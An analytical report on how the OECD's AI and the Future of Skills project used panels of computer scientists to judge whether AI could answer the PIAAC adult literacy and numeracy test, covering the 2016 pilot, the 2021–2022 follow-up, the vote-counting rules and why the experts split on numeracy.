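# How the OECD used expert ratings to measure AI against the PIAAC adult-skills test

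## The adult-skills test and the 2016 pilot

The Survey of Adult Skills is an international test of how well people aged 16 to 65 read, work with numbers and solve problems on a computer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it under its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), and the test itself is usually called PIAAC too. In a 2016 pilot, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists to judge, question by question, whether the artificial intelligence (AI) of the day could answer the test, but no AI system took it. The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 and 2022 with a partly new group of experts. This follow-up was part of a larger project called AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS), led by Stuart Elliott, who had also run the pilot.

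### Why a human test, and why experts

In *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), the pilot's published report, Elliott asked which work skills computers could soon reproduce and what schools should do about it. A list of what computers can do is little help with these questions unless their skills are compared with people's. A computer that reads better than most adults will force a much harder adjustment on the workforce than one that reads only as well as the weakest readers, which will displace few people. Elliott therefore argued in a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that one has to know how many people are better than the computer at a given skill, and how many more could realistically become so. PIAAC already provided data on adults' skills for this comparison, and on how often people use those skills at work.

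Earlier studies had mostly asked experts about whole occupations. In the best known, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, extrapolated to several hundred more, and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk. Two other studies, which the OECD supported, reused those labels but modelled individual jobs. They put the share of jobs at high risk at 9% across 21 countries and 14% across 32, according to *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of the OECD's 2023 report on the follow-up, *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) notes that the raters worked from one-line task descriptions, which gave little idea of how difficult a task was, and that it is unclear how they weighed the essential parts of a job against the minor ones. With a test question, raters can see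 the exact text and question, so two who disagree are, at least in principle, judging the same task.

The obvious alternative to asking experts was to run AI systems and count their correct answers. AI researchers do this constantly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a standard numerical score. ImageNet, for instance, tests whether a system can classify pictures. Baret, Révai and colleagues, in a later account of the AIFS project's methods, gave several reasons for not starting with benchmarks. Benchmarks often covered one narrow task, and nobody had combined them into measures of broader abilities that would be meaningful to policy makers. They missed some skills that matter for people, and they did not always allow a comparison with human performance. Researchers also build benchmarks around what current systems can almost do, so they rarely include tasks that are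 far too easy or far too hard. These arguments come from texts written after the pilot. A more basic obstacle in 2016 was that the OECD had no reason to expect that anyone had built a system for PIAAC's particular mix of questions.

### What PIAAC asks and how it scores

About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies participated in PIAAC's first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. They usually took the test at home with a trained interviewer, in a session that lasted one to two hours and included questions about their background.

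The test imitates everyday tasks. Literacy questions are based on texts such as job advertisements, web pages, e-mails and charts. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, another chapter of the 2023 report, readers may have to find information, work out how parts of a text relate to each other, or judge the text against outside knowledge, for example by deciding whether a source is credible. They do not have to write prose. Numeracy questions deal with matters like household budgets, project resources and statistics in the news. Respondents may have to locate numbers in a table, a map, an image or a phrase such as "the crime rate increased by half", apply a method to them, interpret them or check whether a solution makes sense. The pilot also included the third part of the test, problem solving with computers, but the follow-up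 dropped it.

Elliott's 2018 article describes two literacy questions. In the first, which is of medium difficulty, the respondent sees a web page about making international telephone calls and has to say when a particular calling code is needed. In the second, which is harder, the respondent sees search results for books on genetically modified food, each with a short description, and has to pick the book that criticizes the arguments on both sides.

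PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's position depends on how many respondents get it right, while a person's depends on how many questions they answer correctly and how hard those questions are. Item response theory, the statistical method behind the scale, relates the chance of a correct answer to the distance between the person and the question. The OECD places each question so that a person with the same score has a 67% chance of answering it correctly. That person has a better chance on easier questions and a worse one on harder questions.

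The OECD divides the scale into six proficiency levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5, to make scores easier to understand. The levels apply to both questions and people. Literacy questions at the bottom of the scale typically ask for one fact from a short text. Questions at Levels 2 and 3 involve longer or denser texts and often several steps. At Levels 4 and 5, the reader has to draw complex inferences while ignoring information that looks as relevant as the right answer. The telephone question is at Level 3 and the book question at Level 4. Of the 57 literacy questions, 7 are at Level 1 or below, 15 at Level 2, 23 at Level 3 and 12 at Level 4 or above. The numeracy part has 56 questions.

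The 67% rule also applies to the levels, so a person in the middle of a level answers about 67% of that level's questions correctly. According to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, the results chapter of the 2023 report, an adult in the middle of Level 2 in literacy correctly answers 92% of Level 1 questions, about two-thirds of Level 2 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions. The percentages fall unevenly, but each level up divides the odds of success by a little under six, from about 11.5 to 1 at Level 1 to 2 to 1 at Level 2 and 0.35 to 1 at Level 3.

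A level therefore describes how likely someone is to answer questions of varying difficulty correctly. Our Level 2 adult fails a third of Level 2 questions but answers a quarter of Level 3 questions correctly. When experts place AI "at Level 2", they expect its successes and failures across the whole range of questions to roughly match this person's. AI at that level would therefore still fail some questions at or below Level 2 and answer some harder ones correctly.

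### How the pilot worked

Social scientists who study the economic effects of AI recommended some of the 11 computer scientists, and other computer scientists recommended the rest. The panel's fields included natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), reasoning, commonsense knowledge, computer vision, machine learning and integrated systems. Its members included Ernest Davis of New York University, who works on commonsense knowledge, and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University, who works on reasoning. Elliott defended the choice because the participants were prominent and broadly familiar with the literature on systems that work with natural language, which seems a good qualification for judging literacy questions but a less obvious one for numeracy.

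The group received the materials in advance and met for two days at the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science research. Before rating anything, the computer scientists agreed to judge only techniques already demonstrated in research settings. A technique counted even if no finished product could yet use it to answer PIAAC questions.

A technique that performs well in a laboratory still needs adapting before it can handle PIAAC. Developers might train it on similar examples, or code in information about particular vocabularies or about how charts and tables represent things. If the experts had allowed no adaptation, they would have had to answer No to almost every question, because nobody had built a system for this test. With unlimited adaptation, a No would have been hard to defend for any question, and one expert might have answered Yes assuming a month of work while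 another assumed a decade. The group therefore agreed on a limit of about a year's work by several people, costing no more than USD 1 million. Elliott compared this to what a large company might spend to automate a set of reading tasks that its staff often perform. The follow-up kept the limit, though the OECD describes its criteria as rough.

With the rules in place, the experts individually rated the questions in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers, answering Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could solve them. The group then discussed the ratings. Elliott averaged the ratings across the experts and compared the results with the performance of adults at different levels.

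### What the pilot found

In literacy, the experts expected computers to perform about as well as adults at Level 2. The OECD's later summary gives the same level for all three skills. On average across OECD countries, more than half of adults score at Level 2 or below. For the follow-up, the OECD recalculated the results by majority vote, and by that count the experts rated AI as able to answer 55% of the literacy questions.

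Elliott checked the literacy result in three ways. He left out questions on which an expert was unsure, then looked only at questions with high agreement, then removed the experts with the most extreme views. The result stayed at Level 2 each time. This suggests that it did not depend on any one expert or odd group of questions, but the checks would not have detected an error that most of the panel shared.

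The discussion also suggested why some questions were hard for AI in 2016. A computer could get close to answering the telephone question by searching the web page for the calling code given in the question. Searching for keywords doesn't work for the book question, because none of them picks out the right book, so the system would have to understand the descriptions. The experts thought that the techniques available at the time could do the search but couldn't understand the descriptions.

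Elliott also estimated a reasonable upper bound in two ways. First, he counted a question as solvable if at least three of the experts thought it was, in case only a few knew about a new technique. Second, three of the computer scientists rated what AI would be able to do in ten years. Both methods put computers close to Level 3 in literacy.

Those three experts were looking ahead to 2026, though later OECD texts differ on the date. Baret and colleagues write that the pilot asked about AI "five years from then", which would mean 2021. The summary of the results chapter in the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* refers to projections for 2026, and Elliott's 2018 article describes a ten-year horizon. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, also from the 2023 report, also gives 2026 and names the three as Davis, Forbus and Art Graesser.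 The confusion may come from the follow-up, which asked in 2021 about a point five years ahead, also 2026.

Elliott reported that 62% of workers in OECD countries use the PIAAC skills daily, but at a proficiency that computers were "close to reproducing". Another 25% do not use the skills daily, and only 13% use them daily with higher proficiency than computers. In the United States, half of working-age adults score at Level 3 or higher in literacy, but only 12% reach Level 4 or 5, and Elliott describes other developed countries as similar. The 13% figure is therefore hard to reconcile with computers performing at Level 2. It looks much more like a count of people above Level 3, in which case the pilot's headline figures depend on the upper bound for AI performance rather than the panel's central judgement. Elliott was cautious about the economic implications, because the pilot covered only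 three of the many skills that jobs require and new production technologies often take a decade or more to spread, if they spread at all.

### What went wrong

Some of the difficulties came from using a test designed for people. Its designers could take for granted abilities that nearly all adults share but a computer may lack. One PIAAC question asks respondents to count the bottles in a picture of packaged goods. This is easy for most adults, and the arithmetic is easy for a machine, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it because the packaging hides so much of many bottles that a machine would not recognise them. A low rating can therefore reflect poor object recognition and understate the numeracy that the question is meant to measure. Overfitting can have the opposite effect. Developers can often train a system to answer a particular question without giving it the ability to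 answer slightly different ones, so a high rating can overstate the system's skill.

The face-to-face format also had weaknesses. The OECD had to pay for everyone's travel and accommodation, which made the exercise expensive and kept the panel small. The experts could not choose when to work through the questions, of which there were 113 in literacy and numeracy alone, and they had little opportunity to reflect on them individually. Baret and colleagues still thought the long discussion had been necessary, because the experts first had to work out what a sensible rating task would look like.

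The shortage of time also limited what the experts could learn from one another. No single researcher can know every recent system, so a panel is most useful when a member who has seen a relevant result can explain it to the rest. The OECD later acknowledged that, in the pilot, discussion of a technique's details went no further than mentioning a relevant research article, and that the experts could not work towards a full shared understanding of what computers could do. Experts who had not read the article had to decide whether to trust a colleague's word when they rated the question.

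## Recruiting the experts and collecting their ratings in 2021–2022

The OECD ran the follow-up to see how far AI had advanced since 2016 and to fix some of the pilot's weaknesses. The COVID-19 pandemic ruled out another two-day meeting, so the OECD moved the exercise online. In December 2021, 11 experts rated AI on both literacy and numeracy. Their numeracy ratings differed so much that the OECD asked four specialists to rate that part of the test again in September 2022.

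### The two panels

Six of the 11 experts had taken part in the pilot, and the OECD found the other five mostly through recommendations from the original group. The panel included Yvette Graham of Trinity College Dublin, who works on machine translation and dialogue systems; Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, who works on spatial reasoning and vision; and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, who studies how to evaluate AI systems. The OECD's list of the experts' fields includes some branch of language processing for seven of the 11 and mathematical reasoning for none, so the panel was better equipped for the literacy half of the test than for the numeracy half.

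Recruiting by referral is quick, and somebody competent vouches for each new member. But researchers tend to recommend people whose work they know and respect, so a panel that grows this way may share the interests and blind spots of its first members. Two of the 11 experts, Art Graesser and Vasile Rus, came from the same university, and none worked for the companies that were then building the largest language models. Referral may not explain the absence of people from those companies, since Baret, Révai and colleagues report that experts in industry are often uncomfortable with this kind of exercise because of business secrecy.

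For the second round, the OECD searched publication lists and conference programmes for people who worked on mathematical reasoning in AI, so it relied less on the first panel's acquaintances. It recruited four experts. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had led the work on MATH, a leading benchmark of mathematical problems. Aviv Keren, of the company Anyword, had a background in mathematical logic and mathematical cognition. Pradeep Dasigi and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski worked on systems that answer questions in ordinary language.

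### How the experts gave their ratings

The 11 experts received the test materials a week before the survey opened, then had two weeks to rate all 113 literacy and numeracy questions. Each had a personal link and could return to change an answer, so they had the time for individual reflection that the pilot had lacked. They could also write to the whole group through a mailing list while rating, and several did.

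Before the group met, each expert received a handout showing their rating of every question next to the group's average. The group met online ten days after the survey, for four hours according to the OECD's 2023 report or three according to Baret and colleagues. The experts spent most of the meeting on questions where they strongly disagreed, and also discussed what had made the rating difficult. Afterwards the OECD invited them to revise their survey answers.

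None of the 11 experts revised their ratings after the meeting. Baret and colleagues suggest this was because the experts had already explained at the meeting how they would change their judgements, and because it was impractical to ask busy people to complete such a long survey twice. The project dropped the option to revise from its later studies. The published scores therefore use the ratings that experts gave before they heard each other's arguments, and any changes of mind during the discussion appear only in the OECD's written summary of the meeting.

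### A Delphi exercise with one round

The OECD describes this procedure as a modified Delphi method. In a classical Delphi, experts give their ratings anonymously and independently, a facilitator shows them how the group answered, and they rate again. The rounds continue until the group reaches consensus. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from going along with the majority or deferring to a forceful colleague, while the feedback lets them learn from each other.

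The follow-up gave up some of this protection to allow more communication among the experts. The OECD wanted any member who knew of a relevant system to be able to tell the others at any point, which addressed a complaint about the pilot. The experts were supposed to use this information to revise their ratings, but they never did. In practice, the follow-up was a single survey followed by a discussion, so information could affect the scores only if the experts shared it by e-mail during the first two weeks.

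Some other methods first test the experts with "seed questions", whose answers are already known, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. In one version, known as IDEA, the experts also discuss their first estimates and then individually make a second set, which the facilitator combines using the weights. If two experts put the chance that AI can solve a question at 25% and a third puts it at 100%, the average with equal weights is 50%. If the third expert did well enough on the seed questions to get half of the total weight, the average rises to 62.5%.

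The OECD didn't calibrate its experts in this way, so the follow-up's data don't show which of them were better judges of AI. That is a serious gap when a panel splits, because the OECD can't tell which side has the better record. Baret and colleagues point out that valid weights are hard to obtain and that testing experts may alienate them. Good seed questions would also have been hard to find. The obvious candidates are benchmark tasks that an AI system has already attempted, but an expert who follows that benchmark would remember the result, which says little about how well they can judge a PIAAC question that no system has tried.

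### One number for capability and confidence

For each test question, the experts answered "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" on a five-point scale: 0% (a firm No), 25% (a less certain No), 50% (Maybe), 75% (a less certain Yes) and 100% (a firm Yes). They could choose "Don't know" if they couldn't judge. In the pilot, some experts had used Maybe to express uncertainty, while others had used it to mean a hesitant Yes. The new scale let experts record a hesitant Yes separately, at 75%.

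The scale combines a judgement about AI with the expert's confidence in that judgement. An answer of 25% means that the expert thinks AI probably can't do the task, not that AI would succeed a quarter of the time. An expert who knows of a system that gets this kind of question right three times out of four might answer 75%, because that is the success rate, or 100%, because they are sure that the system can usually do it. PIAAC describes adults by their rates of success, so this ambiguity affects any comparison between the ratings and adults' scores.

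The instructions kept the pilot's rules about existing techniques and a year of preparation with USD 1 million. They also told the experts to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions. Not everyone followed this, and the resulting dispute over narrow and general systems was the main reason the experts split on numeracy.

For every question, the experts also predicted what AI would be able to do in 2026. The OECD chose this shorter horizon because researchers who apply for grants are used to projecting their results three to five years ahead.

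### Abilities that the test takes for granted

A better rating scale couldn't solve the problem with the pilot's question about packaged bottles, where a machine may fail to recognise the objects it has to count. Correct answers are also harder to interpret when they come from a machine. A person who answers one hard question correctly is likely to do well on others of similar difficulty, which is partly why a test can infer an underlying ability from a limited number of questions. In *Overview*, an introduction to the AIFS project's work in these years, Staneva reports experts' concern that this assumption may not hold for machines.

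Some experts proposed first identifying the capabilities that each question requires, such as recognising objects or reading a table, and then rating AI on each capability. The OECD decided against this because the experts would have had to agree on a set of categories, and on which ones each question needed, before rating anything. Instead, it added an open question where experts who doubted that AI could do a whole task could say which parts it could do. For the bottles question, an expert could have answered that AI could count the bottles but not recognise them.

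Only a few experts used this question, and the OECD later dropped it, according to its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023). A second open question, which asked the experts to explain each rating, was more useful. The explanations helped the project team prepare the group discussion and see that experts who gave different ratings sometimes had nearly the same view of the technology.

PIAAC's answer formats caused a smaller problem of the same kind. Depending on the question, respondents click on an option, type an answer or highlight a passage. The experts thought that even clicking could be difficult for a computer that could otherwise solve the task. For the second round, the OECD let them imagine the question in a more convenient format, as long as it still measured the same skill. This deals with clicking well enough, but it's less clear how it applies to the bottles, since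 a format that didn't require the machine to recognise them would also remove much of the question.

### What changed for the second round

The OECD mainly wanted to make clear how general the imagined system had to be. Showing the experts many more questions would have done this best, but PIAAC has a limited supply. The project team therefore wrote a description of the skills, based on the document that PIAAC's designers use to define them, and added nine example questions of low, medium and high difficulty. The experts had to describe a system that could handle the whole domain and then rate that system on each question. Baret and colleagues compare the examples to training data because the examples show what the system would have to learn. Asking for a description also made it harder for an expert to unknowingly imagine a new, specialised system for every question.

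The OECD's accounts differ on whether it also changed the USD 1 million limit. Experts had complained that the sum was too small, and at a workshop in March 2022 they proposed an effort the size of a major commercial AI development project. The OECD's methodology chapter doesn't include a new limit among the changes. In the results chapter, the OECD reports the proposal but adds only that the team "revised the instructions for rating". In Volume 2, it writes that it implemented the proposal in the second round. This is probably correct, since the other two chapters don't contradict it. The one-year limit seems to have stayed, because the four specialists later disagreed about how to allow for progress within that year. None of the accounts gives a sum for the larger budget.

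If the limit did change, the two panels answered somewhat different questions. Their overall numeracy results were still similar, though the first panel's result was 12 percentage points higher at Level 2 and somewhat lower at the other levels. The OECD took this as a sign that neither the new instructions nor the new expertise had much effect. I'd be wary of that inference, if only because the people, the instructions and probably the budget all changed, and nine months of rapid progress in mathematical AI had passed. Some of these changes could have cancelled each other out, and with four experts in the second panel, one person with unusual ratings could change the result a lot.

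### The search for a larger panel

In 2022, the OECD tried to find out whether a panel larger than 11 or 15 experts would have given a different answer. It used science questions from its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. Twelve core experts first rated 20 published questions and discussed them online, much as in the PIAAC follow-up. The OECD then tried to recruit a much larger group to rate the questions individually.

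The OECD drew up a list of 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries, 111 men and 59 women. The core experts had recommended 119 of them, and the project team found the other 51 through laboratories' web pages, lists of conference participants and other organisations. The first e-mail was short and asked only whether the person would like to know more, on the theory that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Those who replied received the details and an offer. The OECD also recruited 19 graduate students through university forums and the core experts.

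| Group | On the list | Answered the first e-mail | Finished the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recommended by the core group | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Experts found by the project team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |

Only 18 of the 170 experienced experts (about 11%) finished. A recommendation seemed to help at the first step, with 29% of the recommended experts replying compared with 20% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

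The 44 experienced experts who had replied were also part of an experiment on incentives. The OECD randomly divided them into four groups of 11 and offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, a third both, and the fourth nothing. The combined offer worked best. More than half of those offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Baret and colleagues conclude that "money matters most". But with groups of 11, that comparison is between at least six people and at most two, so the experiment is a rough guide. The participants said that interest in the assessment was their strongest motive and co-authorship their weakest.

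Each graduate student was offered EUR 250. At the experts' rate of EUR 800, a group of 33 would cost EUR 26,400 for 20 questions, and the two PIAAC tests have 113 in total. The supply of experts and their time are also limited. Elliott estimates in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that probably several hundred qualified people worldwide might be recruited, and each test takes them several hours. The OECD could shorten the survey by giving each expert only some of the questions, but it would then need even more experts to get enough ratings for each question.

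The larger group was less confident in AI than the core group at every difficulty level. Average confidence was 73% in the larger group and 78% in the core group on easy questions, 53% and 62% on medium ones, and 45% and 56% on hard ones. The OECD calls these results similar and concludes that more experts add too little to justify the cost. Both groups were less confident in AI on harder questions, and ratings varied to a similar degree within each group. But a gap that grows from 5 to 11 points is not trivial, and its cause is uncertain because the larger group also had no discussion or advance materials and used a continuous scale from 0% to 100%.

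The larger group was also not entirely independent of the core group. Besides OECD staff and the four numeracy specialists, the chapter reporting the results has 33 authors, the same number as finished the survey. If these are the same people, more than a third of the larger group came from the Universitat Politècnica de València, where the core expert Hernández-Orallo also works.

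## Turning ratings into a score when experts disagree

The OECD had up to 11 ratings for each literacy question and, because it pooled the two numeracy panels, up to 15 for each numeracy question. To turn these into one score per subject, it labelled a question solvable if more than half of the experts with a valid vote thought that AI could answer it, and not solvable if more than half thought that it couldn't. It dropped any question on which neither side had a majority. The score was the percentage of the remaining questions that it had labelled solvable.

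A score of 80% therefore means that most of the voting experts said Yes on 80% of the questions. A panel could produce this score even if none of its experts believed that AI would get 80% of the test right, and even if one of them said No to every question.

### Counting the votes

The OECD counted the votes in three ways. The Yes/No count treats ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as No, and leaves out uncertain ratings ("Maybe" or "Don't know"). The weighted count gives less weight to hesitant experts, so 75% counts as three-quarters of a Yes and 25% as three-quarters of a No. The third count also includes each "Maybe" as half a Yes, because some experts may have meant it that way.

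The choice of count can change a question's result. Suppose one expert rates a question 100%, four rate it 75%, two 50%, two 25% and two 0%. In the Yes/No count, the two Maybes are excluded and Yes wins by five votes to four, so the question counts as solvable. In the weighted count, Yes has 1 + (4 × 0.75) = 4 votes and No has 2 + (2 × 0.75) = 3.5. There are still nine voters, so a majority requires more than 4.5 votes. Neither side reaches that, so the question is excluded from the score.

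The OECD doesn't say outright that it divides by the number of voters, but its results imply that it does. If it divided by the sum of the weights, Yes would win with 4 out of 7.5, and only questions with exact ties would lack a majority. There can't have been many of those, yet the number of numeracy questions with a majority falls from 53 of 56 in the Yes/No count to 42 in the weighted count. Dividing by the number of voters makes the weighted count quite strict. If everyone on the Yes side is hesitant, they need more than two-thirds of the voters to win, because each hesitant vote counts as three-quarters of a vote, and three-quarters of two-thirds is one half.

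With each "Maybe" counted as half a Yes, the Yes side of the invented question rises to 5 votes. It is unclear whether this is enough to make the question solvable, because the OECD's description of a similar measure conflicts with its figures. The description sets a threshold of more than 50% of all ratings, including the Maybes, which 5 out of 11 doesn't meet. Under that rule, a Maybe would add half a vote to both the Yes side and the threshold, so it could never create a majority. Yet the number of numeracy questions with a majority rises from 42 to 48 once the OECD includes the Maybes. If the Maybes don't count towards the total, Yes has 5 out of 9 and the question is solvable. Results from this version are best read as approximate.

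The OECD also tried a stricter rule that requires at least two-thirds of the valid votes to be on the same side. The invented question doesn't meet this rule either, because five of nine votes is only 56%.

In the pilot, Elliott had instead averaged the ratings for each question and then across questions. For the invented question, only two of the 11 experts chose Maybe, the middle of the scale, and the rest were divided over whether AI could answer it. The average rating is 50%, the same as if all 11 had chosen Maybe, so a reader could easily take it to mean that AI has a middling ability to answer the question.

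A clear advantage of averages is that they shift only slightly when one expert changes an answer. If one of the experts who answered 75% had answered 25% instead, the average would have fallen from 50% to about 45%, while the Yes/No count would have switched from solvable to not solvable. The OECD preferred the majority rule because its results are easier to interpret and use only questions where a majority exists, but it acknowledged that the rule ignores minority opinions. This matters little when the minority is one expert in ten, but in numeracy the minority was usually much larger.

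### The scores for literacy and numeracy

*Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the last chapter of the OECD's 2023 report, gives the main results. The table below combines them with the number of questions on which the experts reached a majority. The counts of solvable questions are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Literacy (57 questions) | Numeracy (56 questions) |
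|---|---|---|
| Solvable, Yes/No count | 43 of 54 (80%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |
| Solvable, weighted count | 43 of 53 (81%) | 28 of 42 (67%) |
| Solvable, weighted with "Maybe" as half a Yes | 45 of 54 (83%) | 35 of 48 (73%) |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority, Yes/No count | 48 | 18 |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Uncertain ratings | 20% | 12% |

In literacy, the panel rated AI as able to answer all seven questions at Level 1 or below, 14 of the 15 at Level 2, and around 70% of the harder ones. The executive summary of the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes this evaluation as resting on "high consensus among experts". That description fits the easy questions, where almost nobody said No, but it fits the harder ones less well, because some of them drew roughly equal numbers of Yes and No votes. The experts' individual averages in literacy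 also ranged from 46% to 100%.

The OECD calculates the average majority by taking the share of valid votes on the winning side of each question and averaging these shares. If one question splits six to four and another eight to two, the average majority is 70%. The measure needs careful interpretation because it can't fall below 50%. Without the uncertain ratings, a typical literacy question had about nine votes, so 78% corresponds to a split of seven to two. A typical numeracy question had about 13 votes, so 62% corresponds to eight to five.

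Even random answers would produce majorities. If 13 people each tossed a coin for every question, the average majority would be about 61%, almost the same as the panel's 62% in numeracy. For nine people it would be about 64%, well below the panel's 78% in literacy. Similarly, Baret, Révai and colleagues report that Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low across the project's studies with human tests.

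Nine of the 15 numeracy experts leaned consistently one way. Five said No to most questions, with average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four said Yes to most, with averages between 80% and 100%. Kenneth Forbus and Jim Spohrer both averaged 98%, while Vasile Rus averaged 2%. The outcome therefore depended largely on the other six experts. If all 15 voted, a question typically needed a Yes from four of those six to count as solvable. The OECD acknowledges that a single vote often decided the result and that the scores may be partly arbitrary.

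The experts gave fewer uncertain ratings in numeracy than in literacy, even though they disagreed much more about numeracy. In literacy, 8% of ratings were uncertain on the easiest questions and 20% to 23% on the rest. In numeracy, the share was highest on the easiest questions, at 17%, and lowest on the hardest, at 8%. The experts reached a two-thirds majority on only two of the nine easiest numeracy questions. Some of these nine questions may have been hard to judge for the same reason as the packaged-bottles question.

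To check whether questions with many uncertain ratings were distorting the scores, the OECD removed those with three or more. The results stayed similar in both subjects, although literacy scores for harder questions fell somewhat.

### What the small numbers hide

The three counts give similar scores, but in numeracy that similarity is not very reassuring. Weighting can only shrink a side's total, so a question can have a majority in the weighted count only if the same side already has one in the Yes/No count. Moving from the Yes/No count to the weighted count therefore only removed questions, seven solvable and four unsolvable. The score hardly changed, from 66% to 67%, because the removed questions were divided in nearly the same proportion as those that stayed. In total, the weighted count left out 14 questions, a quarter of the test. If the OECD had treated them all as unsolvable, the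 score would have been 50%, and if it had treated them all as solvable, 75%.

The problem is worst at Level 4 and above, where numeracy has only six questions. In the Yes/No count, five of the six had a majority, and two of those five were rated solvable, which gives 40%. In the weighted count, one of those two lost its majority, leaving one solvable question out of four, or 25%. The drop of 15 percentage points comes from a single question on which some of the experts were hesitant.

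Literacy has a milder version of the same problem. At Level 4 and above, AI scores 70% (seven of ten questions) under the simple majority rule and 86% (six of seven) under the two-thirds rule, which the OECD calls the conservative measure. A stricter rule can raise AI's score because it also applies to No votes. Here it removed two questions rated unsolvable and only one rated solvable. The OECD advises caution about this difference. In numeracy, only three questions pass the two-thirds rule in the weighted counts without the Maybes, and eight pass with them, which the OECD considers clearly too few to evaluate AI.

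### Why the experts split on numeracy

One of the most disputed numeracy questions shows a salesperson's logbook of miles travelled on work trips. The respondent calculates the travel expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. It is a Level 2 question, and the arithmetic is trivial for a computer.

Some experts gave the question a high rating because they argued that developers could train an existing question-answering system on many similar tables until it could answer correctly. Others agreed that enough training might solve this question, but gave it a low rating because they doubted that any system could answer it and all the others. They thought it would take far more work to solve every kind of numeracy problem and combine the solutions in one system.

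The first group rated a narrow system, while the second rated a general one. An expert in the second group who thinks the whole test is out of reach will give a low rating to easy questions as well as hard ones, so the rating depends on more than the question itself. This probably helps explain why the numeracy scores follow the difficulty levels so loosely, with AI rated as able to answer 67% of questions at Level 1 or below, 75% at Level 2 and 63% at Level 3.

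The clearest case is Rus, whose average numeracy rating fell from 70% in the pilot to 2% in the follow-up. He explained at the follow-up's workshop that he had lowered his ratings because he was now imagining a much more general system.

The OECD had told the experts to imagine one system for all the numeracy questions, but they interpreted "one system" differently. One of the optimists proposed training a separate program for each type of question and adding a classifier to identify the type and pass the question to the right program. An expert whose ratings fell in the middle preferred separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving, which could be combined for different tasks. Some of the pessimists imagined a single model trained on many types of tasks and data at once, an approach that was still under development in 2021.

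The classifier would satisfy the instruction, but the experts recognised that it would be "brittle", meaning that small changes to the questions could make it fail. This is the overfitting problem from the pilot. The OECD correctly replies that overfitting affects every test used to evaluate AI, but it is no less important here. An employer wants a bookkeeper who can handle next month's expenses as well as the ones in the interview. The pessimists were imagining the kind of system more relevant to predicting effects on work, even if the optimists were closer to the literal question of whether AI could pass this test.

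The same dispute came up in literacy. Some experts thought "shallow" processing, such as finding the passage whose wording best matches the question, would often be enough. Others thought a system would need to interpret what the text means to answer similar questions outside the test, and gave lower ratings.

The dispute affected the literacy ratings less, probably because the experts could refer to language models such as GPT and to benchmarks that resemble PIAAC's literacy questions, including the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They considered the numeracy questions further from what AI researchers usually work on. These questions were also more varied, with more graphs, images, tables and maps, so the ratings depended more on whether an expert imagined one system for all of them or a separate solution for each.

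### The second round

The four specialists who rated numeracy in 2022 had clearer instructions and had to describe a single system before rating it. Even so, one gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ratings and the other two were in between. This suggests that confusion about generality was not the only problem.

At their workshop, the specialists said that the task was clear and that they could evaluate a single system despite the variety of questions. They disagreed about how to treat the year that the instructions allowed for adapting existing techniques. Mathematical AI was moving fast in 2022, so new techniques that might appear within the year allowed were harder to ignore than they would be in a slow-moving field. Google had just developed Minerva, a language model trained further on quantitative problems, and leading laboratories were working on models that could process both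 text and images.

The three specialists with middle to high ratings thought AI was close to solving the test and that a development project would probably succeed in less than a year. The specialist with the lowest ratings judged the techniques as they stood, which could not yet solve the test, but he agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year. The same forecast could therefore lead to a Yes or a No, depending on whether the expert counted the progress expected during the preparation period.

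The OECD proposed shortening the period, which would leave less room for new techniques but also less time to adapt old ones. In a 2022 study of occupational tasks, according to Baret and colleagues, the project's instructions instead allowed any amount of development effort as long as it used established AI techniques. This seems better because it limits the kind of work instead of the time. Experts could still disagree about which techniques are established, but they would no longer have to guess what might happen in the field over the next year.

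### Was there agreement behind the numbers?

The OECD describes the numeracy results as quantitative disagreement and qualitative agreement. It says both camps in the first panel thought that developers could solve the test with a collection of narrow systems, but that AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. They gave different ratings because they were answering different questions. Rus's explanation and the discussion of the travel expenses both fit this reading well.

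If the OECD is right, though, its numeracy score is hard to interpret. A panel that agreed on these two points should give a high score for narrow systems and a low one for a general system. The published 66% mixes the two, so it depends on how many experts happened to choose each interpretation. Replacing two or three optimists with people who imagined a general system could have lowered the score substantially, even if everyone on the new panel had the same view of the technology.

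There is also less evidence that the experts agreed than that they disagreed. The OECD inferred the agreement from written comments and a group discussion, not from revised ratings. It could have tested the idea by asking each expert to rate every question twice, once for a narrow system and once for a general one. If the experts really agreed, their ratings for each kind of system should have been close together. The second round came closest to such a test because it specified the kind of system, and the ratings still diverged. The one-year allowance is a believable explanation, but it is a new one, which the OECD found after specifying the kind of system had failed to bring the ratings together.

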